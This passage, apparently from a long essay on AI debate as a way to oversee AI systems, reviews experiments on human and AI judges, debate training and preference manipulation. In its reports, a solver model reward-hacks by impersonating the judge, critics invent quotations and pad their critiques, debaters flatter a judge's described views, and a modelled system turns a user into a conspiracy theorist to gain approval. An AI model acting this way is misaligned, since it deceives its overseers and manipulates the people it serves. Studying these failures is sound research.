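Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. The lead among sceptics could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups' leads.

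A single consultant could talk judges out of a correct answer. When mainstream judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5 per cent kept it. Across all sessions with mainstream judges, the judge gave up a right answer in 22.9 per cent of consultancies and 8.6 per cent of debates.

Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they did worse than if they had always said 50 per cent.

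The researchers had two language models classify the arguments, and both found conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates. Stories and appeals to empathy were rare, so the debaters seem to have made little attempt to change what the judges cared about.

### Correcting beliefs about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which people were likely to have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and planets outside the solar system. For each of ten topics, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten matching pairs of specific statements. The false general statement about aircraft is that nobody has built one that can reliably fly faster than sound. Someone who believes this is likely to get a more specific question wrong too. For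 example, she may think the United States lost interest in supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s because it wasn't viable, when the country had banned such flights.

Participants first chose between the two general statements, and the researchers kept the number who chose correctly roughly equal to the number who chose wrongly. Each participant then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. Next they read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 100 words.

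The researchers analysed 507 human judgements across five conditions. Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Yet average confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

In the debate condition, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. If debate had been equally likely to move people in either direction, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. Carro and colleagues put the probability at 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

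But the debate group started out less accurate than a coin toss and 10 points below the consultancy group, so more of its members had a mistake to correct. It finished 9 points above the consultancy group, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people. Accuracy rose 16.3 points in the debate group and fell 2.5 points in the consultancy group, which is stronger evidence for debate, but the debate group's low start may explain part of that difference.

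Most of the gain came from people whose general belief was wrong. Before the debate, 9 of these 45 people chose the right specific statement, and afterwards 20 did. Among the 47 whose general belief was right, the number rose from 29 to 33. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs, though more than half of the first group still gave the wrong answer.

If debate also corrected the general belief, people should do better on related questions that the debaters never discussed. To test this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. For instance, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent.

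This result does not show that the change in belief generalizes. The adjusted p-value was 1.0, so guessing could easily have produced the final figure. People also answered different questions before and after the debate, and the second set may have been easier. They finished with about the same accuracy as in the main debate condition, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the uncertainty range for the difference between the two conditions runs from −15 to +13 points, which is wide enough to include no benefit.

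### Voting and talking after the debate

Condorcet's theorem suggests that several judges might do better than one. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and worked out how each group would have voted, though the members never voted together. They also calculated a vote that gave more weight to more confident people.

| Method | Groups that were right before the debate (%) | Groups that were right after the debate (%) |
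|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

Neither rise is likely to be due to chance. The weighting itself mattered little, since after the debate the weighted vote was correct for only two more groups than an ordinary majority vote.

In another condition, people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Since everyone had read the same debate, they had little new evidence to share. Some may have taken each other's agreement as further evidence, as Glaeser and Sunstein's Credulous Bayesians do.

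### AI systems as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. These are some of the results for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate (%) | Accuracy after the debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

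Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The larger models' training data probably included many of the facts, so they had less to learn than the human judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that Gemma may have been too weak to assess the arguments, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too similar in ability to the debaters to benefit from their arguments.

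The researchers also instructed models to hold a right or wrong general belief. Accuracy then improved significantly for two of the five larger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate seemed to push each judge slightly further towards its assigned belief. Accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the right belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the wrong one, though both changes could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge may be following instructions rather than revising a belief.

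Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges instructed to imitate their human participants. These judges reached 78.5 per cent accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1 per cent for the humans. The two studies used different models, claims and instructions, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. Neither study tested a model trained to predict human verdicts, which is the kind of stand-in Irving and colleagues proposed.

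### Training AI systems by debate

The debaters in these experiments argued as the researchers instructed and did not learn from the verdicts. When verdicts serve as rewards, an AI system could learn to exploit any weakness in the judge. Human judges have such weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that presentation unrelated to correctness moved 369 judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average.

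*Reward hacking* happens when an AI system learns to exploit errors in how its trainers reward it, so its rewards rise while its performance on the intended task stays the same or gets worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debate opponent makes this less likely in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the rewards.

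Researchers trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the ordinary version, the judge read the model's solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, it also read a critique by a second copy of the model, whose task was to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each problem. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

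The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly. This version indicates roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

| Source of rewards | Highest accuracy on problems not used in training (%) |
|---|---|
| AI judge reading the solution alone | 72.6 |
| AI judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7 |
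| Correct answers | 77.3 |

Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the AI judge and the correct answers. The improvement was only 2 points, and Kenton and colleagues consider what happened later more important. Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the solver's answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a real critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained reliable for much longer. This would help developers without an answer key, who can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

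The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. They think players trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

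The judge was easier to fool when Kenton and colleagues prevented it from reasoning at length, and the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. In other runs, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but with training it still learned to solve the problems about as well as it had without that instruction.

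An experiment by Kenton and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that lies are harder to tell than to refute. They trained a critic on the correct answers and rewarded it only for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic learned slowly, even though the same model could learn to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. Knowing that a solution is wrong may therefore not be enough to persuade a weak or stubborn judge. Kenton and colleagues also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

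These results all concern mathematics problems with a single correct answer. On questions without one, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

### Why accuracy can't reveal a change of values

Suppose a judge reads one of Rahman and colleagues' debates about cloth masks. She comes to believe that cloth masks block less virus than surgical masks, and to care more about protecting elderly strangers. Only the change in belief affects whether she calls the claim true. If only her concern for strangers had changed, she would have given the same answer before and after the debate, and the researchers would have recorded no effect.

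These experiments also set the judge's goal. Michael and colleagues scored their judges on the probability they gave to the right answer, so a judge who wants a high score has the same goal before and after the debate. Goeree and Yariv similarly used payments to fix their participants' interests. Some judges may still call a claim true because they like the side that makes it, but the researchers would record that judgment as a belief, possibly a mistaken one.

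To detect a change of values, researchers would need to ask the judge about a choice before and after the debate. They could ask what share of infections masks would have to prevent for her to support making them compulsory on buses. If her answer fell from half to a third while she assumed the same facts, her basic preference would have changed, as Ruth's did. But there is no correct answer, so measuring accuracy couldn't show whether the debate had improved her judgement. Carro and colleagues avoided politically divisive topics for this reason.

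## AI debate on questions of value

The inventors of AI debate hoped that it could handle questions of value, such as how much noise one street should accept so that people in the next town can sleep. Even if everyone agrees on the facts, researchers have no known correct answer to check the judge's verdict against. *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a Future of Life Institute interview, includes Irving's explanation of how debate might handle such questions.

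### Testing debate without an answer key

In AI debate, the judge chooses the system that told her the most useful true thing. Irving's interviewer pointed out that deciding what is useful involves ethics, and Irving agreed. If the question is what a company or the whole world should do next, the useful answer is the right action, so a good debate would have to cover ethics as well as strategy.

He thought researchers would still need some source of truth to tell whether such debates work. They could use a question where they are confident of part of the answer. For example, if two CVs are identical except that one has a white-sounding name and the other a black-sounding name, the name should not affect how they are judged. If a debater can win by using the name to frighten the judge, debate has failed. Or researchers could find two experts who agree on an answer and toss a coin to choose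 one who can win only by arguing for an answer that both think is wrong.

Both tests check whether debate leads judges to values that the researchers or experts already hold. Suppose researchers had run the expert test in 1850 with two lawyers who agreed that a husband should control his wife's property. A debate that persuaded the judge otherwise would have counted as a failure. The tests can therefore detect when debate makes judges worse by accepted standards, but not when it improves on those standards.

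Irving's trust in reflective equilibrium also had limits. If it led to the conclusion that people should lock in their present values because those values are great, he would reject the conclusion. He hoped a debater could win in such cases by arguing that the question is too dangerous to settle yet.

Irving also left open how to combine the views of many people. Each person could reach reflective equilibrium separately before they all vote, but relying on the wrong person's reflection could be disastrous. Or everyone could watch a debate and vote on who won, but majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other, as they did for List's three climate experts. He expected the solution to combine the two approaches but didn't know what it would look like.

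### Which side a debater picks

Some of the researchers who later tested debates on unfamiliar science had already tested debates on questions with no established answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, began with 300 questions. Most were moral dilemmas, and the rest were disputed questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four AI models each question several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently. They call a model's usual answer its prior belief, although on a moral question it is closer to a preference.

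Before a debate, the model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to defend. The researchers had written the description to conflict with the model's usual answer. For example, a model that put doing one's duty above retribution read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but rarely switched when they had no description. The prospect of an opponent didn't reliably prevent this *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear). Two of the models switched more often when they would be arguing alone, and the other two when they would face an opponent.

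The descriptions of the judge were false. The real judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model instructed to be objective. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their usual answers, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The judge's own preferences could also explain this result. When Carro and colleagues repeated a dilemma with different debaters on each side, the judge mostly chose the same answer, with about 84 per cent agreement in debates where both sides wrote at once. Developers train models on similar text, so the judge may have favoured the same answers as the debaters. If so, a model arguing for its usual answer faced a judge already inclined towards it. The researchers didn't measure the judge's answers before the debates, so they can't rule out this explanation.

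Another of their results fits the same explanation. A separate model compared individual arguments without information about who wrote them or what the writer usually answered. It rated arguments against the writer's usual answer as clearer and more relevant, yet these were less persuasive in debate. When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings. Training on such verdicts would partly reward a system for speaking last and for agreeing with the judge.

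### AI models judging everyday quarrels

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) studied debates in which the debaters were also the judges. Three models, paired two at a time, debated 1,000 cases from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose the cases on which human commenters disagreed most. In each debate, the two models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's explanations and gave a verdict again, until they agreed or had completed four rounds.

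| Pair of models | Dilemmas in which each model changed its first verdict (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6 and 41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1 and 28.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1 and 33.3 |

GPT-4.1 rarely changed a verdict it had already stated, but this may not mean that it had firm values, because it readily adopted verdicts that it read before giving its own. It changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. When it took turns with Claude, the two models agreed in the first round in nearly 90 per cent of dilemmas if Claude went first, compared with about 40 per cent if GPT-4.1 did.

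Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each earlier speaker in a round who gave a particular verdict multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving the same verdict by 9.2. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise have given a verdict with probability 0.2, one earlier speaker giving it would raise that probability to about 0.7. The multiplier for Claude was 1.03, which would leave the probability almost unchanged.

The researchers also had another model label the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When two models began by disagreeing and ended by agreeing, the values they cited became 30 to 60 per cent more similar, compared with 6 to 17 per cent when they never agreed. A model may have changed its verdict because its opponent's values persuaded it, or it may have done so first and then cited values that fitted. In a further experiment, the researchers told the models to emphasize empathy.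 The models cited it much more often, but the pattern of changes and agreements stayed largely the same, which suggests that the values a model cites have little influence on how it debates.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, gave each AI debater a persona with an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The debaters argued about 131 quarrels between people who knew each other. Of the persona traits, ideology and personality most affected the first verdicts. They also affected how often debaters came to agree, with libertarian personas agreeing more often than authoritarian ones. By the end of a debate, the models put more probability on the verdict they gave, whether or not it had changed, so a rise in confidence doesn't show that an argument persuaded the model.

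### Why a new verdict may not be a new value

Liu and colleagues also showed that a model's verdict can change easily without any argument. They asked GPT-4o to judge who was to blame in the same quarrels from three perspectives, on a scale from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the others). Its average was 2.72 as an outsider, 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82 when told to imagine being the narrator's opponent. If a debate had moved the average from 1.82 to 3.30, an observer might have concluded that the model's values had changed, but here the shift came only from changing the model's role.

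Several other things can change a verdict. The model may interpret an ambiguous story differently, which is more like a change of belief. It may follow an earlier speaker, as GPT-4.1 did. It may also give a different answer by chance, because such models generate words partly at random. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once.

It is also unclear what a debate could have changed in the model. Debate doesn't alter a model's parameters, so any change ends with the conversation, but the model could still apply a different standard until then. To check, researchers would need to see whether the change extends to cases the debaters never mentioned, because a reversal in a single case is much weaker evidence. Carro and colleagues grouped their dilemmas by the norms in conflict and found, for example, that the models always put obeying the law above keeping a promise. If a debate about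 one such case led a model to put promises first in the others too, with the facts fully specified, it would be reasonable to say that its standard had changed.

### A mediator instead of an opponent

AI can also help people discuss values without taking a side itself. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. Members read the leading statements, vote and write criticisms, and the system then writes a revised statement. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

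*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators.

A debater gains by making one side look better than the other, while this mediator looks for wording that both sides can accept. People can accept such wording without changing their minds. For example, a supporter and an opponent of the airport expansion might both endorse the statement "Any expansion should protect residents' sleep" without changing their beliefs or how much they value quiet.

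Participants' positions before and after are better evidence, and they moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues also found that groups whose members only shared their opinions did not become less divided, so learning what the others thought does not explain the shift well. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), concludes that "some amount of belief change occurred". But a position on the voting age is a policy preference, and someone might come to support a lower age either because she now thinks that teenagers know more about politics or because she now cares more about giving them a voice. The group statement may also have pressured people by presenting a view as the group's own.

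*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a criticism from the political theorist Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximize agreement may conflict with deliberation itself, because Habermas did not hold that discussion should aim at consensus. The mediator does give dissenters some protection. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the mediator's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave the minority extra weight.

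A more recent system removes people from most of the discussion. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user's AI agent interviews her, remembers her views, and then takes part in discussions while she is away. She can later correct what it wrote. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own leanings were replacing the users'. A user who never reads the discussion also can't learn from it or use it to reconsider what she wants.

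### When changing the judge earns a reward

Developers can train both debaters and mediators on people's approval. A system trained this way may get approval more easily by changing what people want than by finding a better answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a model where a person's standard for judging outcomes can change, including through the AI system's actions.

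In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If the system has three chances to show him one and uses them all, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's approval at each moment will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he didn't want this at the start.

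The timing of AI debate makes the problem worse, because the judge gives her verdict after the debaters have had a chance to change what she values. Carroll and colleagues call an objective of this kind "final reward" and think it leaves a system free to influence people. If Ruth's weight on quiet falls from 5 to 3 during a debate, while her estimate of the chance of the jobs stays at 0.4, only the new weight affects her verdict.

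An opponent provides some protection. The system arguing against the expansion loses if Ruth stops caring about quiet, so it has a reason to point out that the other side is exploiting a bias. But it might do better by frightening her until the weight she gives quiet rises to 7. The verdict would then depend on which system was better at changing how much she cares about quiet.

Developers could instead judge the outcome by the standard she had at the start. Carroll and colleagues show that this can lock people into their early views. A therapy chatbot that follows a patient's initial wishes might encourage the unhealthy thinking that he came with. They compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. Their own proposal, *unambiguous desirability*, allows a system to act only if

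the expected value of its policy ≥ the expected value of doing nothing, by every standard the person could come to have.

If Ruth's weight can only be 5 or 3, expansion alone fails this test because it is worth −1 by her old standard. Soundproofing adds 2, so expansion with soundproofing passes, at +1 by her old standard and +3 by her new one. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people's possible standards may differ so much that only doing nothing passes.

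The test also mishandles ordinary learning, because Carroll and colleagues' "cognitive state" includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Clara changed sides because a sound forecast raised her estimate of the jobs from 0.4 to 0.6. By her old estimate the expansion is still worth −1, so the test, taken literally, would rule it out for her too. To allow systems to inform people, the test would have to use the same accurate beliefs when assessing every standard and let only the basic preferences vary.

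### Reflection and manipulation

A rule against changing anyone's values would also exclude much that people want from discussion. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that people change their preferences through learning and reflection, and sometimes on purpose, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation and stresses that people have preferences about how their own preferences change.

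*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to limit how much a system may shift a person's preferences, in a single step and in total. This would prevent sudden transformations, but it doesn't separate good influence from bad. A fall in Ruth's weight from 5 to 3 counts the same whether it came from thinking about the next town's children or from a debater's flattery. The limit could allow many small manipulations and block one large but justified change, such as a racist giving up racism.

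Her approval afterwards isn't enough to decide the matter either, since Bob the conspiracy theorist also approves of what happened to him. A better test is whether the reason that persuaded her still does once she knows how the speaker chose it and has heard the best reply. Flattery usually stops working when people recognize it, but the fact that children in the next town lie awake still matters even if a debater mentioned it only to win.

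It also matters whether Ruth approves of the method in advance. Before the debate, she might agree to hear from people in the next town but not to a system that studies her fears and picks whichever story will upset her most. The debate may change her mind about the expansion but not about which methods are fair. Someone completely changed by manipulation might approve of anything, so her earlier answer is an important check. But it isn't decisive, because people sometimes refuse to hear things they should consider.

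### An experiment with human judges

None of the three studies of AI debaters on moral questions used human judges. An experiment with human judges could apply the test by stipulated facts. Before the debate, 1,000 judges would read about a fictional town's airport and estimate the chance that expansion will bring jobs. They would also say how they would vote if that chance were 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on, with the noise and its effects on both towns held fixed. The chance at which a judge changes her vote is her turning point. *Constructive Alignment* similarly suggests measuring preferences that nobody can observe directly by comparing the choices they lead to in one fixed situation.

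The researchers would then assign the judges at random to four groups.

| Group | What the judges read |
|---|---|
| Debate about facts | Two AI systems argue about whether the jobs will come |
| Debate about values | Two AI systems accept the same facts and argue about how much quiet should count |
| Single advocate | One AI system argues about how much quiet should count, for a side assigned at random |
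| Reminder | A neutral list of the same considerations, without arguments |

Afterwards, everyone would vote and answer the original questions again. If people's turning points typically shift by 0.2 in either direction for unrelated reasons, 250 people per group would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 between two groups. Arguments for and against may move people in opposite directions and cancel out in the average, so the researchers should also compare the size of individual shifts, regardless of direction, with the size of shifts after the reminder alone.

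The answers would separate judges whose votes look identical. These three all switched from opposing the expansion to supporting it:

| | Chance of jobs, before and after | Turning point, before and after | Vote with only the new belief | Vote with only the new turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | For | Against |
| Second judge | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.50, 0.35 | Against | For |
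| Third judge | 0.40, 0.47 | 0.50, 0.45 | Against | Against |

A new belief explains the first judge's switch and a new preference explains the second's. The third judge needed both.

To look for manipulation, the researchers would then show the judges how the systems had chosen their appeals, along with the best reply to the side that had moved them. Suppose an advocate for the expansion had lowered the average turning point from 0.50 to 0.40, and it rose back to 0.48 after the judges saw this material. Four fifths of the original change would have depended on hearing only one side or not knowing the speaker's methods. If the average stayed at 0.40, reflection would be a more plausible explanation. Because the last speaker may have an advantage, half of the judges should also see an answer to the reply. The researchers could repeat the questions three months later and add one about a motorway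 that nobody had debated.

Developers could use the same measurements in training, calculating each verdict from the judge's belief after the debate and her turning point before it. The second judge's vote would then count as a vote against, and a debater would gain nothing by changing what judges want. But this rule would also preserve the judge's starting values, including any prejudice that a good debate might have corrected. Developers could instead accept a new turning point if it persisted after the reply, but they would then be assuming that the judge's second thoughts are better than her first, which the experiment can't establish.
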